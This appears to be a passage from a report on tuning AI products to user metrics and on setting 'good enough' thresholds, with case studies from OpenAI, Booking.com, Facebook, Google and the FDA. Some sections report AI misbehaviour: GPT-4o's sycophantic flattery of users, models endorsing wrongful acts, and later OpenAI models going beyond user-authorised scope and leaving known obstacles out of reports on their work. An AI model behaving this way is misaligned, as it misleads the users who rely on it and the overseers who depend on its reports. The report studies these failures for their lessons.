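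Those estimates of N are far apart, but acting on them loses little. The true gain is 1.83 at N = 2,100 and 1.94 at N = 42, compared with 2.00 at the peak. Locating the peak more exactly takes many more labelled answers. By the standard used earlier for thumbs-up rates, about 60 per setting are enough to show that N = 16 beats N = 4, but about 1,800 are needed to show that N = 1,000 is worse than N = 147. On a curve like this one, an operator does better to pick a reasonable N from a small sample than to label enough answers to find the exact optimum.

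The operator should label mostly high-scoring answers. About 99% of the answers that best-of-147 selects are in the reward model's top 3%, but a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about 30 from that range.

Real curves can also be much steeper. On one of Yu and colleagues' test sets, ordinary best-of-N lost about nine-tenths of its accuracy between its peak and N = 512, so choosing too large an N could be a serious mistake. An operator who can collect only a few labels should start with a small N, raise it only after checking answers selected at the higher setting, and repeat the check whenever the reward model or the task changes.

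## What happened when live products were tuned to user metrics

Companies often tune live products using measures of user behaviour, such as which answers users rate highly, what they click on and whether they come back. OpenAI, Booking.com and Facebook all found that a product can improve on such measures while serving people no better, or even worse. At OpenAI and Facebook, choosing a better measure would probably have helped more than stopping the tuning sooner, while some of the tuning at Booking.com had stopped producing benefits. Nobody can be sure, because none of the three kept a comparison version that it tuned less or to a different measure.

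### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the combined model. With the April update, OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. One change added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

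OpenAI also tracked how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April. A spokesperson told them that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

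The engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested these on some users. One version, which employees called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. User approval shaped the update both as a reward during training and when the company chose among the finalists.

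Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward gives a frank answer 5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 2 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, so testing each change alone would show no problem. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher by a point.

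### What the testers noticed

Before a launch, employees who specialise in the model's behaviour spend time talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI writes that during this check, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), though some felt the model was slightly off and worried more about its tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries instead report that the team found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

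If the testers had identified the fault, OpenAI already had an informal measure of it and chose to follow the user metrics instead. If they had only a vague feeling that something was slightly off, the decision was harder, because withholding every such update might block a lot of good ones. Neither account reports how often testers had felt this way about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It could block a launch on safety grounds, but the tests for that mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how chatbots mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

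OpenAI launched HH, an update to ChatGPT, because the people who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

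OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback before a release.

### Would stopping sooner have helped?

OpenAI's users would have avoided the worst of the flattery if the company had kept GG, its version from late March, instead of replacing it with HH. But GG was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and they report that GG was one of them. OpenAI still went back to GG after withdrawing HH, because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

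An operator who stopped one update earlier would therefore still have had a flattering chatbot. Stopping two updates earlier might have avoided the flattery, but would also have lost the gains in mathematics and coding. The operator could not have used ratings and return visits to decide where to stop, because flattery raises both.

A satisficer who watched the same measures would have been no safer. They would have kept GG, a sycophantic model, if its ratings were good enough, and otherwise HH was the obvious next choice.

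OpenAI could have had a guardrail metric for sycophancy, which would have addressed the fault directly. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI had already listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid but was still working on a test for it. The usual objection to guardrails, that nobody can set a limit on a harm they have not thought of, therefore does not apply here.

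A/B tests can also miss harm that affects few people, because they compare averages. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and later examined a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test group of 10,000 users would include about seven such people.

An A/B test needs about 34,000 users per version to detect a doubling of that rate, by the standard this report used for thumbs-up rates. ChatGPT had far more users than that, but in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and a larger A/B test of ratings would not have found them. The rate alone also does not show that the chatbot caused anyone's illness.

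### Why ratings reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what ratings capture and what they miss. The researchers first tested how often 11 leading models take the user's side. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed the acts described in 47% of statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal behaviour.

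The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit community had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. The chatbot that took their side did so about as often as leading commercial systems do.

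The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

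A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or by return visits would choose the flattering one in every experiment. In its first statement about the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring over a longer period helps only if the company measures the right outcomes. Daily return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on them too.

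In the conversations about real conflicts, flattery raised the rated quality by 0.46 points and reduced willingness to make amends by 0.49. A sample of 800 people was enough to detect both the preference for flattery and the harm. A company could therefore measure such effects with an ordinary survey if it asked about something other than the chatbot.

OpenAI's testers had worried mainly about tone. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral, machine-like ones. Whether a reply took the user's side affected how sure people became and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone made no significant difference to either. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make them less likely to be swayed.

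The experiments have limits as evidence about tuning. They compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so a small reduction in flattery might have a much smaller effect on ratings. Participants said whether they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. OpenAI's A/B test did record return visits, and these also rose with the more flattering version. In the experiments that used real conflicts, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

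### Pressure from the old measure

An operator with a better measure may still find the old one hard to give up. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

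In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

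Some evidence suggests that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. If they do, a rise in daily use could come partly from people who are doing badly, and the company would still count it as success.

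### Booking.com's better models

The travel website Booking.com published a candid account of how it tuned its models. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes about 150 models that customers encountered on the site. Some recommended places to stay, some selected which reviews to show, and others adjusted font sizes and background images. Teams of data scientists, managers, designers and engineers tuned them, partly for accuracy in predicting stored data.

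The company then ran a randomised trial of each new version to see whether it improved business results, such as the share of visitors who made a booking. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the paper, reports that across 23 models the teams had tried to improve, the correlation between the change in a model's accuracy and the change in bookings was −0.1.

This result shows only that further gains in accuracy were a poor guide to further gains in bookings, not that accuracy is worthless. With 23 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3. The teams were also comparing new versions with models that already worked well, and a proxy that separates good models from bad ones may be a poor guide to small differences among good ones. The models as a group did pay off, and projects that used machine learning tended to bring higher returns than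 other successful projects.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four possible reasons, which have different implications for when to stop.

| Possible reason | What happens | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No value left to gain | The model is already so good that a better one brings in no more bookings | Stop tuning |
| Few customers affected | The old and new versions treat nearly everyone alike | Stop, or run a much longer trial |
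| Unsettling accuracy | Customers dislike a site that seems to know too much about them | Measure how customers react |
| Wrong measure | The model wins more clicks, but not more bookings | Change the measure |

The second reason is mainly about measurement. As tuning continues and versions become more alike, each improvement affects fewer people and becomes harder to confirm. Booking.com compares two models only on the visitors they would treat differently. Suppose a new version raises the share of these visitors who book from 5% to 5.2%. By the same standard as before, a trial needs about 190,000 of them for each version. That takes 760,000 visitors in total if the models disagree about half of all visitors, and 7.6 million if they disagree about only 5%.

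The last reason is over-optimisation. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was looking at. People clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but had so many near-identical choices that fewer went on to book. Stopping sooner might have limited the damage, but training the model to predict bookings would have removed its cause. Bernardi and colleagues report that changing the problem a model solves often achieved more than improving the model. For example, a team could infer customers' preferences from the text of guests' reviews instead of from clicks.

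The paper does not report how often each reason applied, so we cannot tell from the 23 results how much of the tuning was wasted and how much was aimed at the wrong measure. But the trials did catch these problems, because they counted bookings directly. They also picked up side effects that accuracy scores leave out. When Booking.com deliberately increased its site's latency by about 30%, the booking rate fell by about 0.5%. A model whose predictions would raise bookings by 0.4% would therefore reduce bookings overall if it slowed the site that much.

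Bookings are a proxy too. A customer who books the wrong hotel counts as a success on the day and may not complain until weeks later, so Booking.com also looked at cancellations and calls to customer service. Some other outcomes also take time to appear. When a model predicts whether a guest will write a review, for example, the teams can't check the prediction until the trip is over. In the meantime, they examine how the classifier's scores are spread. Two clearly separate groups of scores suggest that it can tell the two kinds of case apart. This check helps engineers find a faulty model early, but it doesn't help them judge whether a sound one is worth having.

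### Facebook's weight on emoji reactions

From 2018, Facebook tuned its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Its formula, like Twitter's, gave different weights to different responses. Citing internal documents, The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" had counted five times as much as a like. In 2019, Facebook's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The company reduced the weight on reactions in stages, and in 2020 it set the weight on "angry" to zero.

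Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting a "love" reaction, while a false rumour has a 4% chance of getting a like and a 6% chance of getting an "angry" reaction. The table shows how the weight on reactions determines which post ranks first.

| Weight on a reaction | Photograph's score | Rumour's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 3.2 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
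| 1.5 | 0.215 | 0.13 |

The rumour ranks first at any weight above 3.2. To fix this, Facebook had to change what it was counting. Better predictions would not help, because these predictions are already correct. A satisficing feed that showed any post scoring at least 0.25 would not help either, since both posts would qualify.

Lowering a weight removes one known fault, but the feed still ranks posts by how people respond to them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) write that engagement is often only a crude proxy for what users get out of a recommendation. A person may react angrily to a post but be glad to have seen it, or scroll past an article that turns out to be useful. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to ask people what they value, or find other evidence of it, and then check whether the new weights bring the feed closer to that.

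## Who sets the acceptable level, and when should the search reopen?

Satisficing requires someone to decide what counts as a good enough configuration, which can be harder than finding the best one. Simon expected people to learn a reasonable level from experience. A company with customers, competitors and perhaps a regulator also needs a level it can defend to others. It can require a configuration to beat current practice, negotiate a level among its staff, work out what users will tolerate, or agree criteria with a regulator.

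### Beating current practice

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that a model only needs to be better than what the organisation does now, whether that is a written rule, an informal habit or nothing at all. They draw on fifteen years of work on government systems, including one meant to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. Its developers compared it with the rule court services already used to set priorities. A comparison with a theoretical optimum would have given the court nothing to act on. The system succeeded by producing a smaller and more equitable jail population.

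This approach also stops people from blocking a useful system by asking for ever more improvement. But the organisation has to write down what it currently does, and De Unánue and Sobrino say that many organisations resist this because their current practice is often embarrassing.

The acceptable level is only as demanding as the practice it is based on. In the support chatbot's search, the configuration from trial 20 would pass because its rate of solving customers' problems was one point higher than the original's. A company that released it would miss the further five-point gain from the trial 5 configuration.

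Current practice also changes with each release. Suppose a team accepts any cheaper configuration that scores at most one point below the one in use. Ten updates in a row could pass this test and leave the product ten points worse. To prevent this, the team can also compare every candidate with the original configuration.

### Negotiating a level

If staff disagree about what a system is for, the current version is little help in deciding how good the next one should be. In *Recommenders With Values*, the BBC's recommender team describes its recommendations as "editorial choices at scale". The recommendations have to engage the audience but also serve the broadcaster's public mission to inform, educate and entertain.

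Hansen and colleagues studied how a team decides that a recommender is good enough to release. The team set provisional thresholds using several metrics and qualitative judgements, then ran A/B tests on the candidates. At that stage it was still negotiating the thresholds and readjusting them to accommodate different values and constraints. The researchers conclude that establishing "good enough" is a political process.

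A team can have good reasons to move a threshold after a test. The results may show that the threshold was unrealistic, or that meeting it would push out programmes the broadcaster has a duty to promote. But a team that wants to launch can also move the threshold to match its candidate's score.

If a team measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a lucky improvement, and decides afterwards which one matters, it has a 23% chance of finding support for a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Simon's satisficer also lowers the acceptable level after failures, but by a set amount that doesn't depend on how close the latest candidate came. A team can get similar protection by agreeing in advance who may change a threshold and why, and by testing the candidate on new users after any change.

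### Working from what users tolerate

Google's engineers choose a level by asking how much failure users will accept. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that each service has a *service-level objective*, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.01% is the *error budget*, so a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet this objective.

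Product managers usually set a reliability objective for the quarter, which allows a certain number of failures, and monitoring software counts them. Developers can release new versions until failures reach that number. Releases then stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

Google treats its reliability objective as both a minimum and a maximum. The engineers want to exceed 99.99%, but not by much, because further reliability takes time away from new features and users would hardly notice it. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one.

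The acceptable level can also depend on cost. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900. Engineers optimise when they make this calculation, then use the result as a satisficing threshold. When reliability can't be priced, the engineers suggest looking at the failures users already experience. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and there is little reason to improve a service that already fails less often than its users' connections.

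Failures are harder to count in a chatbot. Software can log a failed request automatically, but the company may not learn that a chatbot has falsely promised a refund until someone reads the conversation. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains such a promise, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding any.

Failures also differ in severity. Google contrasts a fault that stops profile pictures from loading with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second could justify taking the whole service down. A team with a single error budget for both could use all of it on privacy breaches, so serious failures need their own limits.

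### Writing the level down for a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree some future changes in advance. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

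The manufacturer sets the plan's acceptance criteria before making a change, according to a summary by the law firm Knobbe. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommended that manufacturers commit to recording any change that fails its criteria and not making it. They may repeat the test if they find that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, explains that a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that is outside the plan or cannot meet its criteria.

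Suppose a plan requires software to detect 90% of melanomas, and a retrained version detects 89.5%. The BBC's team could discuss whether 89% would do, but the manufacturer generally can't lower the figure on its own, because changing an authorised plan usually takes another submission to the FDA. The FDA also recommended testing each new version against both the original device and the latest one, which guards against a slow decline over many updates.

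A written level depends on the judgement of the people who write and review it. Manufacturers propose their own criteria, so the FDA's reviewers have to notice when one is too low. The plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw, and a badly chosen criterion is as hard to change as a good one.

### Do levels hold under pressure?

An acceptable level has little effect unless the organisation will reject something it wants to release when it falls short of that level. The best-known recent cases concern whole releases, which combine many changes, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies treat a single threshold or ranking weight.

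In April 2025, OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' misgivings. In September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within the scope users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

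The previous version may have been hard to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If this was one of the two evaluations, a single violation would have made the new model score worse than GPT-6 Astra.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por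 el riesgo* (2026).

Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults Jain cited for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have found the new fault milder, or accepted it in return for improvements elsewhere. Jain had said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The reports give no numerical threshold for either decision, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. Although the episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product at an awkward moment, it only weakly supports the idea that OpenAI kept the same standard.

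Lowering the acceptable level is sometimes reasonable. Google lets a team that is having trouble launching new features loosen its service-level objective, which makes sense when users won't notice the extra failures. But a team under pressure to launch would ask for this even if users would notice. Google's engineers acknowledge that error budgets work only if the people responsible for reliability have the authority to stop a launch.

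### When a good configuration stops being good enough

A configuration can fall below the acceptable level without anyone changing it. Suppose the support chatbot solves 70% of billing problems and 45% of technical ones. If 80% of the problems it handles are about billing, it solves 65% overall, just above an acceptable level of 64%. Then the company launches a complicated product, and half the problems become technical. The chatbot now solves 57.5% overall, although its success rate on each kind of problem hasn't changed.

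The cases a system handles can change over time, which is called *data drift*. New users can also change the acceptable level. In 2006, Google set a lower availability target for YouTube than for its office software, because YouTube served consumers and needed new features quickly. A company that starts selling a consumer product to hospitals may have to raise its standards even if the product's scores haven't changed.

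A configuration can fall below its acceptable level even when no better one exists. Technical problems may simply be harder, in which case the company has to choose between accepting a lower level, hiring more staff and sending those customers elsewhere. A configuration may also stay above its level for years while a new language model makes much better ones possible, and a satisficer who watches only the level will not notice.

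### Systems that change their own data

Some drift comes from the system itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if acting on it affects the outcome (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers often treat this kind of drift as ordinary drift and retrain the model on newer data.

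Retraining may eventually reach a *performatively stable* model, which is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so training again on those data returns the same model. But a different model might do better on the data its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

The same mathematics can describe a film website that promotes a film more heavily to people it expects to watch it. Suppose 70% of the genre's fans and 30% of other people watch the film when the site's prediction is a neutral 50%. Each percentage point above 50% in the prediction for fans raises the share of fans who watch by a quarter of a point. Predictions below 50% for other people lower their viewing at the same rate.

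The table shows the results of several predictions for fans, with mirror-image predictions for everyone else. The last column is the average squared error, which would be 0.25 if the site predicted 50% for everybody.

| Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (best) | 80% | 0.170 |

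An operator who starts by predicting that 70% of fans will watch sees 75% watch, retrains, and predicts 75%. In the next round 76.25% watch, and with further retraining the predictions settle at 76.7%, where they match the outcome. If the operator predicts 90%, only 80% watch, but the squared error is lower than at 76.7%. This is because the heavier promotion makes fans behave more alike, so they are easier to predict. An operator who began at 90%, the best setting, and retrained would move away from it, first to 80% and then towards 76.7%.

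The operator could find the better setting by trying different predictions on separate groups of users, because each group's behaviour would reflect its own configuration. However, the setting is better only in predictive accuracy, which the site achieves by promoting the film to people who already like the genre and hiding it from others. That may not be what anyone wants.

The difference between the stable prediction and the best one matters less when predictions have little influence. If each point of prediction changed viewing by 0.05 points instead of 0.25, the stable prediction would be 71.1% and the best one 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point close to the best one when the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model, but without those conditions retraining may never settle.

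De Unánue and Sobrino cite this work in support of satisficing, arguing that the optimum moves as people look for it. But in Perdomo and colleagues' model, the same configuration always produces the same data, so the best setting stays fixed and only the retraining target moves. The argument is stronger when people learn or institutions change over the years, though even then a moving optimum is a better reason to check a system regularly than to expect less of it.

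### Deciding when to search again

An operator can write down in advance what will reopen the search. The FDA's two examples of triggers for retraining are new data reaching a certain quantity and drift over time. The table lists others, based on the reasons a configuration can go out of date.

| Trigger | What to check first | When to search again |
|---|---|---|
| The share of solved problems falls below its floor | Whether the previous configuration also does worse on today's cases | If both do worse; otherwise restore the previous one |
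| The mix of questions changes | The score for each type of question | If the new mix puts the overall score below the floor |
| Enough new data arrive | Whether a model trained on them does better on held-back cases | If the gain is worth the cost of a full search |
| Trials become cheaper or a new model comes out | The expected gain from a few trials | If that gain exceeds their cost |
| The company changes its goal | Whether the current score still measures it | After choosing a new score and level |

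The first check matters because the same fall in quality can call for opposite responses. The company may need a new configuration if its customers have changed, but if a recent release caused the fall, more releases could make it worse. This is why Google stops releases when the error budget runs out.

False alarms can trigger unnecessary searches. Suppose the chatbot solves 66% of problems and the floor is 64%. If the company phones 1,000 customers a month, the measured rate has a 9% chance each month of falling below the floor by luck. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. If a false alarm starts a search of ten trials, the company spends $20,000 looking to replace a configuration that still works, and noisy scores may lead it to choose a worse one.

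Waiting for two low months in a row reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to less than 10%. If the true rate fell to 60%, this rule would still detect the fall by the second month 99% of the time. But if the chatbot handles 20,000 problems a month, the extra month of waiting leaves about 1,200 more unsolved. Phoning 4,000 customers a month would avoid the wait and give fewer false alarms, but it would cost an extra $15,000 a month.

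Every release also carries some risk of a new fault, and frequent changes make it harder to learn from the data. If viewers take a month to respond to new recommendations but the film website retrains every week, it will be learning from people who are still reacting to earlier versions. The operator should wait until viewers' behaviour has settled before judging a configuration, unless that configuration is doing serious harm.
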